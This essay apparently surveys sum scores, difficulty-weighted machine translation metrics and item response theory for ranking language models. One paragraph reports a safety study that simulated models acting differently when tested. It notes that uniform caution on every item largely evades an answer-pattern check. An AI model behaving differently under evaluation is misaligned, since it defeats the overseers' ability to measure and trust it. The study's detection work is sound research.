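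McNeish and Wolf (2020) argue in *Thinking twice about sum scores* that researchers should have to justify adding up items as they would any other model. A sum score is equivalent, apart from its scale, to a factor score from a model in which every item has the same loading and the same amount of error. Researchers often cite a study that validated a questionnaire using a model with unequal loadings, then score it with equal weights. On a common depression questionnaire, for example, an item about suicidal thoughts counts the same as one about fatigue.

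Their main example uses the results of 301 pupils on six short cognitive tests from 1939. Two of these pupils had the same total of 28, but their factor scores were 1.43, well above average, and −0.88, well below it. That difference looks alarming for anyone who relies on totals.

However, three of the tests measure verbal skills and three measure speed. The first pupil scored 15 on the verbal tests and 13 on the speed tests, while the second scored 6 and 22. The factor score depended almost entirely on verbal skill, because the verbal tests had loadings of about 0.8 and the speed tests had loadings of about 0.2. It therefore penalised the second pupil, who was better at speed than at verbal skills. McNeish and Wolf themselves found that a model with one ability fitted the data badly and a model with two fitted well. When they scored the two groups of tests separately, the sum scores shared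 99% of their variance with the factor scores for verbal skill and 96% for speed.

In their reply, Keith Widaman and William Revelle argue that a researcher can reasonably add up items as long as they all measure one thing, even when their loadings differ. In their view, the loadings then matter only for choosing the right reliability formula. They also point out that equal weights stay the same from one study to the next, whereas estimated loadings change with every sample. Factor scores from two studies may therefore measure slightly different things.

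Klaas Sijtsma, Jules Ellis and Denny Borsboom went further in 2024 and called the sum score psychometrics' greatest accomplishment. They argued partly that the count orders people correctly under far more models than the Rasch model. Suppose the items measure one ability, answers are independent among people of equal ability, and success on every item becomes more likely as ability rises. Then, for any level of ability, the proportion of people above that level is at least as high among those with more right answers as among those with fewer. This holds even when people can guess and the items discriminate unequally. The result is about groups, so it doesn't show that Ana and Ben are equally able, but it justifies ranking people by the count when nothing else is known about them.

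McNeish (2024), in *Practical Implications of Sum Scores Being Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, has no major disagreement with the mathematics but doubts that praising sum scores will improve research. Many researchers never check whether their items measure one thing, and a defence of sum scores may encourage this. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom, in *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy*, reply that better teaching could help and that different methods often give similar results anyway. They suspect that large differences arise when researchers have noisy data and no clear theory of what they are measuring. They add that sum scores are easier to explain to test takers.

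The argument has continued in other papers. *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy* also responds to Robert Mislevy, who asked in the title of a 2024 paper whether sum scores are a great accomplishment or "intuitive test theory". In *Thinking About Sum Scores Yet Again, Maybe the Last Time*, Widaman and Revelle say McNeish misrepresented several of their claims.

McNeish and Wolf are right that researchers should check what their items have in common before adding them up. But their example is much stronger evidence against mixing two abilities in one score than against equal weights. They also accept that a sum score is good enough to decide who has passed a classroom quiz, so the dispute matters little for ordinary examinations, though it matters more for questionnaires that combine several symptoms and for research that needs very precise scores.

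### When weights do make a difference

Weights matter most when a score has only a few parts that don't correlate strongly. Kılıç and Doğan cite textbooks by Ghiselli and Guilford, which concluded that weighting items differently works better on short tests and when the average correlation between items is low. Ghiselli thought it had little effect once a test had between ten and twenty items.

An examination with a multiple-choice section and an essay has only two parts, so the section weights need more care than the weights of individual questions. Childs and colleagues describe work by Wainer and Thissen, who found that weighting sections by the time they take, a common practice, usually gives a less reliable total than the best weights would. But the weights that maximise reliability can leave the essay with very little influence. Benton cites Kane and Case, who found that giving more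 weight to the more reliable section improves validity only up to a point. After that, the total loses too much of what the other section was supposed to measure.

Small changes in rank also matter near a pass mark. In the hundred-question test with a correlation of 0.2 between questions, the weighted total and the count correlate at 0.996. If half the candidates pass, switching from one score to the other still changes the result for about 29 in every thousand. In an entrance examination as large as Indonesia's, that share would be thousands of people.

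Childs and colleagues found larger differences on a mathematics test for ninth-grade pupils in Ontario. They tried three ways of dividing the points among multiple-choice, short-answer and longer questions. The weighted and unweighted totals correlated at 0.974 or higher, so the choice of weights made little difference overall. But when they sorted the pupils into five performance levels, only 67% to 76% were placed in the same level as under item response scoring, depending on the weights and the version of the test. Nearly all the others moved by one level.

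Some of this disagreement had nothing to do with weights. The item response scores ignored questions that a pupil left blank, while the totals counted them as zero. Also, only about half of the pupils had item response scores more than one standard error from the nearest level boundary. For the rest, neither method could establish the right level with much confidence. Better weights might place a few more of these pupils correctly, but a longer test or a second look at borderline papers would probably help more.

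Comparing counts is also unfair when people answer different questions. Even under the Rasch model, the total is sufficient only for a known set of questions. Examiners who use adaptive tests therefore have to take difficulty into account, and so do researchers who compare AI models on different sets of tasks.

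## Difficulty weights in the scoring of machine translation

In *Difficulty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation* (2021), Zhan, Liu and colleagues at the University of Macau applied difficulty weighting from examinations to machine translation. They assumed that examinations give more weight to questions few people can answer, though only some do. They treated translation systems as the candidates and the words of a good translation as the questions. A system earns more credit for getting a word right when most systems get it wrong.

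Every year, developers enter their systems in the shared tasks of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where all the systems translate the same new texts and people rate the results. Human ratings are expensive, so developers also use automatic metrics, which compare a system's output with a human translation of the same text, called a reference. Researchers judge a metric by how closely its scores correlate with the human ratings. By 2019, many metrics correlated well across all the systems but poorly among the best few, whose translations had become very similar. Difficulty weights were an attempt to solve this problem.

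### How the weights work

Older metrics mostly compare the words themselves. BLEU counts the short runs of words that the output shares with the reference, and TER counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference. Both penalise a system for writing "film" where the reference has "movie". BERTScore, the metric that Zhan and colleagues modified, gives partial credit for similar meanings. It uses BERT, a language model that turns each word into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning in context. BERTScore measures the similarity of two words as the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction.

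BERTScore matches each word in the reference to the most similar word in the output. The average of these similarities is the recall, R, which falls when the output leaves something out. BERTScore also matches each word in the output to the most similar word in the reference. The average of these similarities is the precision, P, which falls when the output contains something the reference lacks. The final score, F, combines R and P.

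The new metric, DA-BERTScore, adds weights to both halves. Let s(t) be the similarity between a reference word t and its closest match in a system's output, and s(h) the similarity between an output word h and its closest match in the reference. With K systems, n words in the reference and m words in the output, the formulas are

d(t) = 1 − (sum of s(t) over all K systems) / K

R = Σ d(t)s(t) / n

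P = Σ d(h)s(h) / m

F = 2PR / (P + R)

The difficulty d(t) follows the 1 − p formula but allows partial credit by using average similarity in place of the pass rate. An output word that also occurs in the reference takes d(t) as its weight. Any other output word gets a weight of 1, so a reasonable word that no other system produced keeps its original score.

For example, a German report on a financial crisis contains the sentence *Die Bank brach zusammen*, and the reference translation is "The bank collapsed". One system writes that, and two others write "The bench collapsed", because *Bank* can mean either. Suppose identical words have a similarity of 1, and "bank" and "bench" have a similarity of 0.7. Every system gets "the" and "collapsed" right, so those words have a difficulty of 0. The difficulty of "bank" is 1 − (1 + 0.7 + 0.7)/3 = 0.2.

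| | "The bank collapsed" | "The bench collapsed" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERTScore | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Weighted recall | 0.2 × 1 / 3 = 0.067 | 0.2 × 0.7 / 3 = 0.047 |
| Weighted precision | 0.2 × 1 / 3 = 0.067 | 1 × 0.7 / 3 = 0.233 |
| DA-BERTScore | 0.067 | 0.078 |

The recall gives more credit, as intended, to the system that translated the difficult word correctly. But the mistranslation still gets the higher score, because "bench" isn't in the reference and so has a weight of 1. That gives it more than three times as much credit in the precision as the right word.

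This is an inference from the published formulas, and Zhan and colleagues don't discuss it. It doesn't depend much on the numbers in the example. If the other words have no weight, an exact match on a word of difficulty d contributes d to both sums. A substitute with similarity s contributes ds to the recall sum and s to the precision sum, so it gets a higher F than the exact match whenever s is greater than (1 + d)/2. At a difficulty of 0.2, any similarity above 0.6 is enough. The many words with small positive weights in real sentences lower the threshold further.

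A weight of 1 would be neutral if the other weights averaged 1, but Zhan and colleagues found that most difficulties were close to 0. Either giving unmatched words the average difficulty of the sentence or leaving the weights out of the precision calculation would probably fix most of the problem.

The recall has a different weakness, which Stanley and Wang pointed out in examinations. Suppose 21 of 22 systems translate the word "not" correctly and one leaves it out, so that the closest match to "not" in its translation has a similarity of 0.3. The difficulty of "not" is then about 0.03, and that system loses almost nothing for reversing the meaning of the sentence. It would lose far more for missing an unusual adjective that most of the others missed too.

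### The results at WMT19

Zhan and colleagues tested the metric on the WMT19 translations between English and German, with 22 systems in one direction and 16 in the other. The table shows how strongly each metric correlated with human ratings, for all systems and for the top 30%.

| Metric | English to German, all | English to German, top 30% | German to English, all | German to English, top 30% |
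|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.952 | 0.460 | 0.888 | 0.808 |
| TER | 0.982 | 0.598 | 0.797 | 0.883 |
| BERTScore | 0.990 | 0.204 | 0.949 | 0.271 |
| DA-BERTScore | 0.991 | 0.974 | 0.951 | 0.693 |

The weights made almost no difference when all the systems were included, but among the best English to German systems they raised the result from 0.204 to 0.974. The gain for German to English was also large, but DA-BERTScore still did worse than both BLEU and TER.

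These figures are absolute values, so a metric that ranked the systems backwards would also look good. This happened among the top English to German systems, for which the paper prints individual scores. BLEU's correlation with the human ratings was −0.46, and TER also tended to favour the systems that people rated lower. BLEU and TER may also have ranked systems backwards from German to English, where their figures are high.

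Only six systems make up the top 30% from English to German. DA-BERTScore ordered 13 of their 15 pairs correctly, and BERTScore ordered 8. A random ordering would get at least 13 right about once in 36 attempts, so luck is unlikely to explain DA-BERTScore's result but remains a real possibility. If the six were a random sample of strong systems, a rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from 0.77 to almost 1 for DA-BERTScore and from −0.73 to 0.87 for BERTScore. Zhan and colleagues also varied the number of top systems and found that DA-BERTScore did well each time, but the groups overlap, so the results are not independent.

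Most of the gain comes from two systems. BERTScore ranked Microsoft Research Asia's system first and Facebook's fifth, while people rated Microsoft's fourth and Facebook's first. For the other four systems, ordinary BERTScore already has a correlation of 0.86 with the human ratings.

The German to English evidence is weaker still. In the paper, Kendall's rank correlation with the human ratings is 0.548 for DA-BERTScore and 0.183 for BERTScore. With four systems, two of them tied in the human ratings, a metric gets 0.548 when it orders four of the other five pairs correctly and 0.183 when it orders three correctly. Assuming that both correlations were positive, the weights corrected the order of one pair.

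The fault in the precision may even have helped. Among the six English to German systems, Facebook's had the least overlap with the reference according to both BLEU and TER, and Microsoft Research Asia's had the most. A metric that rewards departures from the reference would tend to raise Facebook's system and lower Microsoft Research Asia's, as DA-BERTScore did. This can't fully explain the ranking, because DA-BERTScore put the University of Cambridge's system last even though it had the second-lowest BLEU score.

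The paper's examples fit both explanations. In one, the reference translates "right" in "I'm standing right here in front of you" as *genau*. Microsoft Research Asia's system leaves the word out, and Facebook's uses *direkt*. BERTScore rates Microsoft's translation slightly higher, while DA-BERTScore rates Facebook's higher. Zhan and colleagues credit the difficulty weights with catching the omission. But *direkt* isn't in the reference, so it also has a weight of 1 in the precision, while every word in Microsoft's translation is in the reference and has a lower weight. Separate results for recall and precision would show which effect was larger.

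A reward for departing from the reference would do more harm if developers trained their systems to score well on the metric, which is a realistic worry. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that the system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic metrics in all but one language pair but did considerably worse with human judges. They suggest this happened because its developers had used two automatic metrics in training.

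DA-BERTScore also takes its weights from the systems it ranks, so adding a system can change every system's score. Developers therefore can't compare scores from two papers unless both papers used the same set of systems.

### Keeping the texts on which systems differ

The same group, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2021), tried another method in *Variance-Aware Machine Translation Test Sets*. They point out that the easiest and hardest exam questions don't distinguish between candidates, because everyone gets them right or everyone gets them wrong. So they removed the segments, mostly single sentences, on which the systems scored about the same, rather than giving hard words more weight.

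One study scored every system's translation of each segment with BERTScore's recall and calculated the standard deviation across systems. It then dropped the 60% of segments with the lowest standard deviations and weighted the rest equally. For questions scored 0 or 1, this method would favour those with pass rates near 0.5. In the WMT20 English to German test, the remaining segments were of moderate difficulty, though slightly harder than average.

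For most language pairs, long sentences were more likely to be removed. They are hard to translate, but all the systems tended to fail on them in much the same way. Sentences with rare words and proper nouns were more likely to stay. This is a problem for the original weighting idea, because a difficult passage may be of very little use in showing which system is better.

Zhan and colleagues built 70 of these reduced test sets from five years of WMT data and tested them with BLEU, three versions of BERTScore, and two other metrics that use language models. The average correlation with human ratings rose in 23 of the 30 combinations of year and metric, fell in four and stayed the same in three. The median gain was 0.005. The correlation for BERTScore's F rose from 0.947 to 0.969 on the WMT18 data but fell from 0.963 to 0.960 on WMT19. They chose the 60% figure by trying different values on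 the WMT20 data, which makes that year's gains a little less convincing.

These improvements are much smaller than the rise from 0.204 to 0.974, but far more evidence supports them. Using 40% of the text, the method also does about as well as the full test, or slightly better, which saves a lot of computing when developers test a system repeatedly.

A high standard deviation doesn't guarantee that a segment is informative. The systems' scores might vary because of luck, like those on the coin-toss question, or because the reference uses an odd phrase that only some systems happened to match. *CULTURE-CMT* (2026), a benchmark of social media comments, deals with part of this problem by generating two translations of each comment and asking a language model why they differ. A comment counts as hard if the translations reflect different readings of the source, but not if they only use different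 words. *TACTICS* (2026) uses a list of linguistic features that tend to separate systems and chooses test sentences that contain them.

Selecting which segments to evaluate can also save human effort. *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025) found that choosing segments by the variance of their metric scores worked better than the usual practice of choosing them at random. It also warns against picking only the segments with the lowest average scores, because if a system makes a kind of mistake that the metric can't detect, the segments containing it will look easy and the human judges will never see them.

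### Predicting which texts are hard

Variance can identify useful segments only after several systems have translated them, but the organisers of a new test would rather know beforehand which texts are hard. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) defines a text's difficulty, for a given system and target language, as the quality score of that system's translation, so a lower score means a harder text. An estimator has to predict these scores without access to the translations.

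The paper tested estimators on the WMT24 texts, whose translations people had already rated. For each translation system, it measured how well an estimator's ranking of the texts agreed with the human ratings, then averaged the results. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Estimator | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Best possible with one prediction per text | 0.224 |
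| Sentinel-src-24, a model trained for the task | 0.182 |
| Translating with four other systems and scoring the results automatically | 0.177 |
| Length of the text | 0.121 |
| GPT-4o, told the target language | 0.080 |
| Complexity of the grammar | 0.080 |
| Rarity of the words | −0.040 |

An agreement of 0.182 means that, ignoring ties, the best estimator picks the harder of two texts about 59% of the time. This is not very good, but an estimator that makes one prediction per text for all systems and languages can't do much better, because different systems struggle with different texts. Even GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, the most similar pair in one comparison, had an agreement of only 0.221 on which texts were hard. Counting the words in a text worked better than asking GPT-4o how hard it was.

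Even weak predictions of difficulty become useful when there are many texts to choose from. Using Sentinel-src-24 to pick the hardest WMT24 texts lowered the systems' average human scores nearly as much as the best possible selection. Selecting by length or by a language model's difficulty estimates was hardly better than choosing at random. Sentinel-src-24 didn't seem to favour texts full of errors, though its predictions correlated with length at 0.66.

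That preference for long texts could be a problem if the aim is to tell systems apart, because the systems' translations of longer texts differed less from one another on two measures of variety. The actual difficulty of a text had correlations of 0.47 and 0.49 with these measures, but the difficulty predicted by Sentinel-src-24 had correlations of only 0.01 and 0.09. The estimator is therefore good at finding texts that lower every system's score, but much worse at finding texts that the systems translate differently.

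Researchers have also used the original version of this estimator to rewrite ordinary texts to make them harder to translate. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) notes that judging the results with the same estimator would be circular, so it has three systems translate the new texts and uses other metrics and human judges to assess the translations.

### Do harder texts separate the systems?

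The organisers of WMT25 subtitled their report "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". They used a newer version of Sentinel to select difficult news articles, social media threads and speech transcripts, then removed unsuitable texts by hand. They used literary texts without selecting for difficulty because they had too few to choose from.

The literary texts were the easiest. Kocmi and colleagues list the best system's human scores in each domain for translation from English into twelve languages, and the literary score was the highest in eleven. For Czech, for example, it was 96.1, compared with 89.9 for news, 87.7 for speech and 86.5 for social media. This would be expected if the selection worked, but the kinds of text also differ in other ways. The speech transcripts were produced by software and contained recognition errors, which Kocmi and colleagues think probably made them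 the hardest. Including a random sample of news articles alongside the selected ones would have been a clearer test of the selection.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared hard texts with ordinary ones in *HardMTBench*. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate about 80,000 pairs of Chinese and English texts for specialist knowledge and translation difficulty, combined these ratings with the density of technical terms, and kept the 10,000 hardest, balanced across twelve subjects. They then used a language model to score 22 systems. The Chinese to English scores spanned 7.87 points on FLORES-200, a widely used general test, and 15.74 points on the harder texts.

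Much of that extra range comes from the weaker systems. Among the ten highest scores on each test, the range grew only from 1.34 to 1.75 points for Chinese to English translation. For English to Chinese, it grew from 0.80 to 3.07, which is a real improvement. But as with pupils' grades, a wider range of scores doesn't prove that the scores are more accurate, and the comparison has no human ratings to check them against.

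Some of the difficulty ratings also look doubtful. Gemini rated finance, law and healthcare harder than average, but the systems' average scores were highest in those three fields. Gemini may have given too much weight to specialist vocabulary, which language models often handle well.

Developers still have good reason to want harder tests. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the company Cohere, describes WMT24++, an expanded version of the WMT24 test, as mostly solved by the top systems and significantly easier than WMT26. For the 2026 test, WMT (2026) also planned to give each text instructions, such as a glossary or a required level of formality, and to count failure to follow them as a translation error.

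Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Last Translation Benchmark*, judge a text's difficulty by whether translation systems fail on it. Contributors submit a text, a correct translation, and rules describing the mistakes to look for. The benchmark accepts the text only if all but two of about ten systems break at least one rule and the human translation breaks none. One English example is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Leading systems translate "nurses" into Czech with a feminine word, although the phrase "men's world record" shows that the nurses are men.

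Each of the 3,456 accepted texts counts equally, and a translation passes only if it satisfies every rule. On a subset of 911 texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about 42% and Google Translate about 2%. Of five ordinary metrics, three put Gemini ahead by 7 to 13 points, but the two that don't use a reference translation put Google Translate ahead. The ranking by rules agreed closely with human judges, at 0.905 on the same kind of scale as before, compared with 0.349 for language models that judged the translations without rules. But people rated only six systems and the human translations, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one at WMT19.

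Most of the difficulty seems to be in noticing the problem. When Zouhar and colleagues showed language models the contributors' rules before they translated, the average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8%. When the models had to write their own rules first, the rate was only 13.0%.

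## Treating AI models as test takers

DA-BERTScore is based on the idea that rare successes deserve more credit. Other researchers have borrowed item response theory instead, treating language models as the test takers and benchmark questions as the items. They rank the models by estimated ability rather than by accuracy, the share of items answered correctly.

### From a table of answers to a ranking

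The method starts with a table with one row for each language model, one column for each item, and a 1 or a 0 in every cell. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) takes its table from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of results hosted by the company Hugging Face. The table covers more than 3,000 models and five benchmarks, which test things like school science, arithmetic and common sense.

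They first dropped any item that more than 95% of the models passed or whose correlation with the total score was below 0.1, because such items couldn't help to separate the models. They also left out a few models whose near-zero scores made the estimates unstable.

The next step is to choose an item response model. Li and colleagues used the 3PL, which allows for guessing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* used the 2PL, because a guessing parameter clearly improved the fit on only one of its eight benchmarks.

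Nobody knows the abilities or the item parameters beforehand, so the software has to estimate both from the same table. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) describes one way to do this. The program starts with rough values and finds the abilities that best fit the answers. It then holds those abilities fixed while it improves the item parameters, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. After each round it resets the zero and unit of the scale, because adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions.

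With few test takers, some estimates can become extreme. Suppose the five strongest models pass an item and all the others fail it. A steeper item curve always fits these answers better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. A prior prevents this by treating extreme values as improbable from the start. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested how much priors help by splitting its language models into two halves. It picked the 25 most discriminating items using one half, then re-estimated their discrimination using the other. Without priors, the items kept 28% of their apparent discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests. With priors, they kept 68% and 76%.

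Once the item parameters are fixed, each language model gets the ability estimate that best fits its answers, and the models are ranked by these estimates.

### The case for reporting ability

Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* that accuracy gives too little information. Their example is GPT-4o, which scored 85.7% on a benchmark of medical questions. Its errors on the other 14.3% could come from missing knowledge, momentary lapses or bad questions, and the percentage doesn't distinguish between these causes.

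They argue that an ability estimate comes with a measure of its uncertainty and can be compared across tests. If a medical system scores 20% on one benchmark and 99% on another, neither score means much by itself. But if some models have taken both benchmarks, an evaluator can put the two on a common scale. Ability is also measured relative to other models, so an estimate of 1.6 is 1.6 standard deviations above the average of the group used to estimate the item parameters.

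They also point out that running one language model through the whole of HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, takes more than 4,000 hours of GPU time, or about $10,000 in fees. Much of that goes on questions that are far too easy or too hard for the model.

Some of these advantages are smaller than they seem. Accuracy also has a standard error, which is about 1.1 percentage points for a score of 85.7% on 1,000 questions. The reference group's average goes out of date quickly as new models improve. Zhuang and colleagues write that solving a difficult item obviously can't be equated with solving an easy one, but when everybody answers the same items, the 2PL gives extra credit for an item's discrimination and none for its difficulty.

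A better argument is that an improbable pattern of answers, like Ben's, can be a sign that a score shouldn't be trusted. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* used such patterns to check for models that behave differently when tested. The researchers imitated this behaviour by telling models to be as cautious as possible during an evaluation. When the models were extra cautious on only some of the items, the check flagged at least 90% of the runs, but it also flagged one genuine model in ten. When they were extra cautious on every item, the check caught only 35% of the runs, because the answers looked like those of a model that really is cautious. Comparing the new ability estimate with an older one caught 84% of these runs.

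### Adaptive benchmarks

In 2016 John Lalor, Hao Wu and Hong Yu introduced item response theory to language processing, using people's answers to build the scale. In 2019 they showed how to estimate the item parameters from the answers of many AI systems instead. In 2021 Pedro Rodriguez and colleagues proposed leaderboards that estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination along with each system's ability.

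Later researchers were more interested in shortening the tests. In 2024, tinyBenchmarks reduced MMLU, a test of knowledge in dozens of subjects, to 100 items that still gave a good estimate of the full score. All language models answer the same 100 items, whereas adaptive benchmarks choose different items for each model, as the computer does in Samejima's adaptive test. Fluid Benchmarking, from 2025, does this for models still in training and gives each the same number of items.

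Li and colleagues' system, ATLAS, tests finished models. After the first item, it picks each new one at random from the five most informative, to avoid relying too heavily on one type of question. It stops when the standard error is small enough, but always gives at least 30 items and at most 500. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, an average of 41 items out of 5,600 gave ability estimates within 0.157 of those from the whole set, on a scale where most models lie between −3 and 3.

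The saving from adaptive selection looks smaller when the comparison is with a random sample of the same length. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full scores on three benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. By 50 items, the random sample did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. The comparison favors random sampling because the target is the average over the whole benchmark, which a random sample tends to represent well. Adaptive selection is most useful when a test must be very short.

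A short test can also predict the full score well even if the statistical model behind it is wrong. Li and colleagues measured the fit of three systems with a statistic on which values above 0.10 count as poor. ATLAS stayed below 0.07 on all five benchmarks, while tinyBenchmarks ranged from 364 to 647. Values that large probably mean the calculation failed, perhaps because tinyBenchmarks estimated up to 15 abilities from only 395 language models. The poor fit matters mainly to people who want to interpret the abilities, not just estimate the full score.

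### Many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, treats whole benchmarks as items. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) now draws on 41 benchmarks, which are linked through language models that have taken several of them. A model's expected score on a benchmark follows the 2PL curve, with the model's capability as the ability, the benchmark's slope as the discrimination, and a percentage score in place of a right or wrong answer. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Epoch wrote with researchers from Google DeepMind, introduced the approach and used it to forecast capabilities and estimate how fast algorithms improve.

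Epoch explains the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A language model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. The curve predicts that a model at that level would score about 91% on WeirdML and 99.8% on ARC-AGI, so a better model could hardly score higher on ARC-AGI.

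Epoch changed its method on 4 November 2026 to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The new version finds a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope, rather than a single best fit. It then reports the average of each model's plausible capability values with a 90% interval. The two anchor models have no interval because they define the scale. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify.

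The new version can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so it replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%. Less than two weeks after the change, Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. Taken alone, a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI puts a language model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% puts it 22 points above. The index also takes the model's other results into account, but an arbitrary ceiling is still a poor basis for comparing the strongest models, because they score 100% most often.

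### When does the ranking change?

If every language model answers every item, item response theory changes the ranking very little. Under the Rasch model it changes nothing, because ability depends only on the number of right answers. Under the 2PL, items have different weights, but this matters little because benchmarks are long. For 1,000 items with an average correlation of 0.1 between items and discriminations mostly within a tenfold range, the formula for unequal weights on a long test gives a correlation of about 0.998 between the weighted score and plain accuracy. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes that every pair of items is equally correlated.

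Li and colleagues emphasise the differences between ranking models by ability and by accuracy, but the rank changes they report are better evidence of how closely the two rankings agree. They found that models with identical accuracy received different abilities, and that 23% to 31% of models moved by more than ten places, which is a small change in a list of 3,000. Even if two scores correlated at 0.999, about 85% of the models near the middle of such a list would move by more than ten places.

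Raw scores can mislead when the table of results is incomplete. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) gives the example of two systems that took different tests. System A has an ability of 2 and answers only hard items, with a difficulty of 1. System B has an ability of −0.5 and answers only easy items, with a difficulty of −1.5. Each system's ability is one unit above the difficulty of its items, so with a discrimination of 1 both score 73% and seem equally good.

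A third system that has taken both sets can show the difference. If its ability is 0, it scores 27% on the hard items and 82% on the easy ones. The log-odds of these scores, ln(p/(1 − p)), are −1 and 1.5, so the hard items must be 2.5 units harder. A and B got the same score on items 2.5 units apart, so A's ability must be 2.5 units higher. Item response software does this for every overlap in the table at once.

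Kang tested this with simulations in four settings. In each, Kang chose the true abilities, generated answers from a 2PL, removed some of them, and compared the ranking by average score with the ranking by estimated ability. Some weak systems faced only the easier items, and some strong ones faced mainly the harder items. The table shows how well each ranking correlated with the true one.

| Simulated setting | Cells filled | Average score | 2PL ability |
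|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drug trials | 65% | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Self-driving cars | 60% | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Security products | 67% | 0.809 | 1.000 |

In the simulation of security products, averaging ranked the true third-best system first because it had faced easier attacks. The true second-best system fell to fifth because most of the attacks it faced were sophisticated.

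Kang then varied the proportion of missing cells from none to 70%, and the gap between the easiest and hardest items from 0.5 to 5 units. With no missing cells, the correlation for averages stayed above 0.95 however much the items differed in difficulty. It fell as low as 0.77 when cells were missing at random, and as low as 0.24 when the missing cells depended on difficulty. The correlation for the 2PL never fell below 0.993.

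All these results come from simulations that favoured the 2PL, because the 2PL also generated the data. Each system made between 100 and 1,000 attempts at each item, far more than on most real benchmarks. The near-perfect figures for the 2PL therefore show how well it works when its assumptions hold and there is plenty of data. The failure of averaging is more general, because easy items produce higher scores than hard ones whether or not the data follow a 2PL.

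Item response theory also can't correct for every kind of missing result. If a developer tests a model on three equally difficult benchmarks and publishes only the best result, adjusting for difficulty leaves that lucky score unchanged. Kang acknowledges that estimates may be biased when results are missing for reasons the statistical model doesn't capture.

Kang recommends item response theory whenever more than 5% of the cells are missing or the items differ greatly in difficulty, and advises evaluators to report both rankings. Averages did well on complete tables, so using item response theory there just because the items differ in difficulty seems unnecessary. If two language models have answered enough of the same items, an evaluator can also compare them on those items alone.

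Adaptive benchmarks always produce incomplete tables, and the gaps depend on difficulty, so accuracy on them says almost nothing about which model is better.

### Few test takers, many of them related

Critics of the whole approach object that language models are very different from human examination candidates. There are also fewer of them in these studies. Livingston's minimum for using the 2PL with people was 250 responses per item, but Fluid Benchmarking used only 102 language models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* used 192, and only 169 of them had answers for all eight benchmarks, which together contain more than 5,000 items.

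Takayama and Shimizu point out that asking the same language model again measures that model's behaviour more precisely but doesn't add another test taker. The precision of an item's difficulty estimate depends mainly on how many different test takers have tried it.

Many language models are also closely related. Of the 192 in the safety study, 36 come from Alibaba's Qwen family. Suppose 100 models consist of 20 families of five, and the answers to an item correlate at 0.8 within each family. The usual formula for clustered samples divides 100 by 1 + 4 × 0.8, or 4.2, so the models estimate the item's pass rate about as precisely as 24 unrelated models would. The leaderboard's thousands of entries include many variants of the same few models, so their number also overstates how much independent evidence they provide.

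Shared training data causes a similar problem. If a popular website contains a wrong answer, several models with little else in common may learn it and fail the same item. This violates item response theory's assumption that test takers answer independently of one another once their ability is accounted for.

To test whether relatedness among models distorts the item parameters, Li and colleagues estimated them without whole families of models and, in another test, without the newer models. The parameters carried over reasonably well to the models left out. This is good evidence that the scale works for more than the models used to build it, but it doesn't correct the error margins, which should be wider when the models are related.

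Takayama and Shimizu's version of the 2PL accepts either right-or-wrong scores or the probabilities that some models provide for each option of a multiple-choice item. Two language models may both pick the right option, one with a probability of 0.51 and the other with 0.99, and right-or-wrong scoring loses this difference. In simulations, adding models with probabilities improved the item parameter estimates more than adding the same number with only right-or-wrong scores. When precise probabilities were already available, adding the noisier right-or-wrong scores could increase the error.

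These gains depend on both kinds of record having the same average. Suppose a language model gives the right option a probability of 0.4 and each of three wrong options 0.2. If it always outputs the most likely option, the record of right and wrong answers shows 1 every time, while the record of probabilities shows 0.4. Takayama and Shimizu acknowledge that the two records must come from comparable procedures. When they combined real MMLU results from two sources, estimated ability shifted systematically between the two ways of running the test. Models that reason at length before answering often have no usable probability to report.

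### Should discrimination vary?

Researchers also disagree about whether to use the Rasch model or the 2PL for language models. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, likelihood-ratio tests rejected Rasch's assumption of equal discrimination on all eight safety benchmarks, meaning that the 2PL's better fit was unlikely to be due to chance. But Rasch did better on seven of the eight by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises a model for each extra parameter.

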